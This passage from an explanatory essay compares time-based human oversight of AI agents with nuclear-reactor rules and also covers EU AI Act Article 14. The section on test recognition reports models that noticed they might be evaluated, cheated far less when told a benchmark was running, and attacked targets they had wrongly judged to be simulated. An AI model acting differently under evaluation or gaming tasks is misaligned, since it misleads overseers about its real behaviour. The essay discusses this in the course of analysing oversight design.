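Nothing in the table helps with the email. No response is fast enough once the records have left, so the company has to block the message or require approval before the agent sends it. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the general point that emergency stops and rollbacks may be useless against irreversible actions.

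### When the machine may recognise a test

The most serious objection to treating an AI model like reactor equipment is that the model, unlike a pump, can take account of the possibility that someone is testing it. A pump may fail in an accident because the water is hotter or the power is weaker than in the test, but engineers can try to reproduce those conditions.

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. That figure does not show whether the model behaved differently as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audit, in which awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which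 direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put a related Anthropic model in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single environment. If the same difference applied elsewhere, a developer whose model recognised the test would underestimate the rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

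Models can also make the opposite mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the July incident in which the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying the model thought nothing was real.

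More testing doesn't solve this. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate under test conditions is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. However many tests the developer adds, the calculated limit applies in use only if the model behaves the same way there as it did in the tests.

Operators responded faster in the simulator than in the plant, which is a milder version of this problem, and nuclear engineers could use plant records to correct for it. Records of real use could serve the same purpose for AI models, but only if the monitors notice the failures. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening faster than they anticipated.

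This objection weakens the time rule less than it weakens most safety arguments, because the rule limits the credit given to people and doesn't require predicting how the model will behave. In the database example, the company assumes that the agent will do the wrong thing as fast as its permissions allow. The company can measure the cap on deletions, the delay before the alarm and the engineers' response times without relying on the model, as long as the alarm responds to missing orders and not to what the model writes about its intentions. It can therefore conclude that an engineer who needs 32 minutes is not a safeguard against a two-minute fault, even if nobody understands why the agent would cause one.

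The rule does much less to show that a system is safe. When it disqualifies the engineer, safety depends entirely on the automatic safeguard, and if that safeguard is another AI model, the doubts about testing apply to it too. A fixed limit in the database avoids some of these doubts, because engineers can send it forbidden commands and check whether it blocks them. An engineer with four hours to act may still misread the alarm, as operators at Three Mile Island did for more than two hours.

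### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems but sets no time test. *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use or by the product they belong to. The shop's database agent would probably not be one. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limitations, watch for anomalies, override its output, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

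Article 14 sets no response time. The only number it gives is for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The international reactor rule also gives no figure in minutes, but it requires the time before a manual action to be "sufficiently long". Under Article 14, a regulator would have to infer that requirement from the word "effectively".

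AESIA's guide to the article gives the example of an insulin pump that delivers a wrong dose, unchecked by a doctor, because of a faulty blood reading. Under the nuclear test, a maximum dose built into the pump could count as a safeguard against a dangerous dose at midnight, but a doctor's review of the pump's records each morning could not. The review would still be useful for detecting gradual errors.

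A more specific standard may follow. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has a clause on the "reaction timeframe" and another on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Both come after a clause on identifying risk scenarios, much as a reactor analyst starts with the accident and then works out the time available. If the final standard has companies derive a time for each scenario, it will resemble the NRC's case-by-case reviews. A single minimum for every system would be closer to the European thirty-minute rule but would suit AI less well, because the acceptable delay could be seconds for a payment system and weeks for one that ranks job applicants.

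The public enquiry on the draft closed on 7 October 2026. According to the annotated *Article 14* on the AI Act Documents site, the obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Companies that start timing their supervisors now could have more than a year of measurements before the obligations apply.
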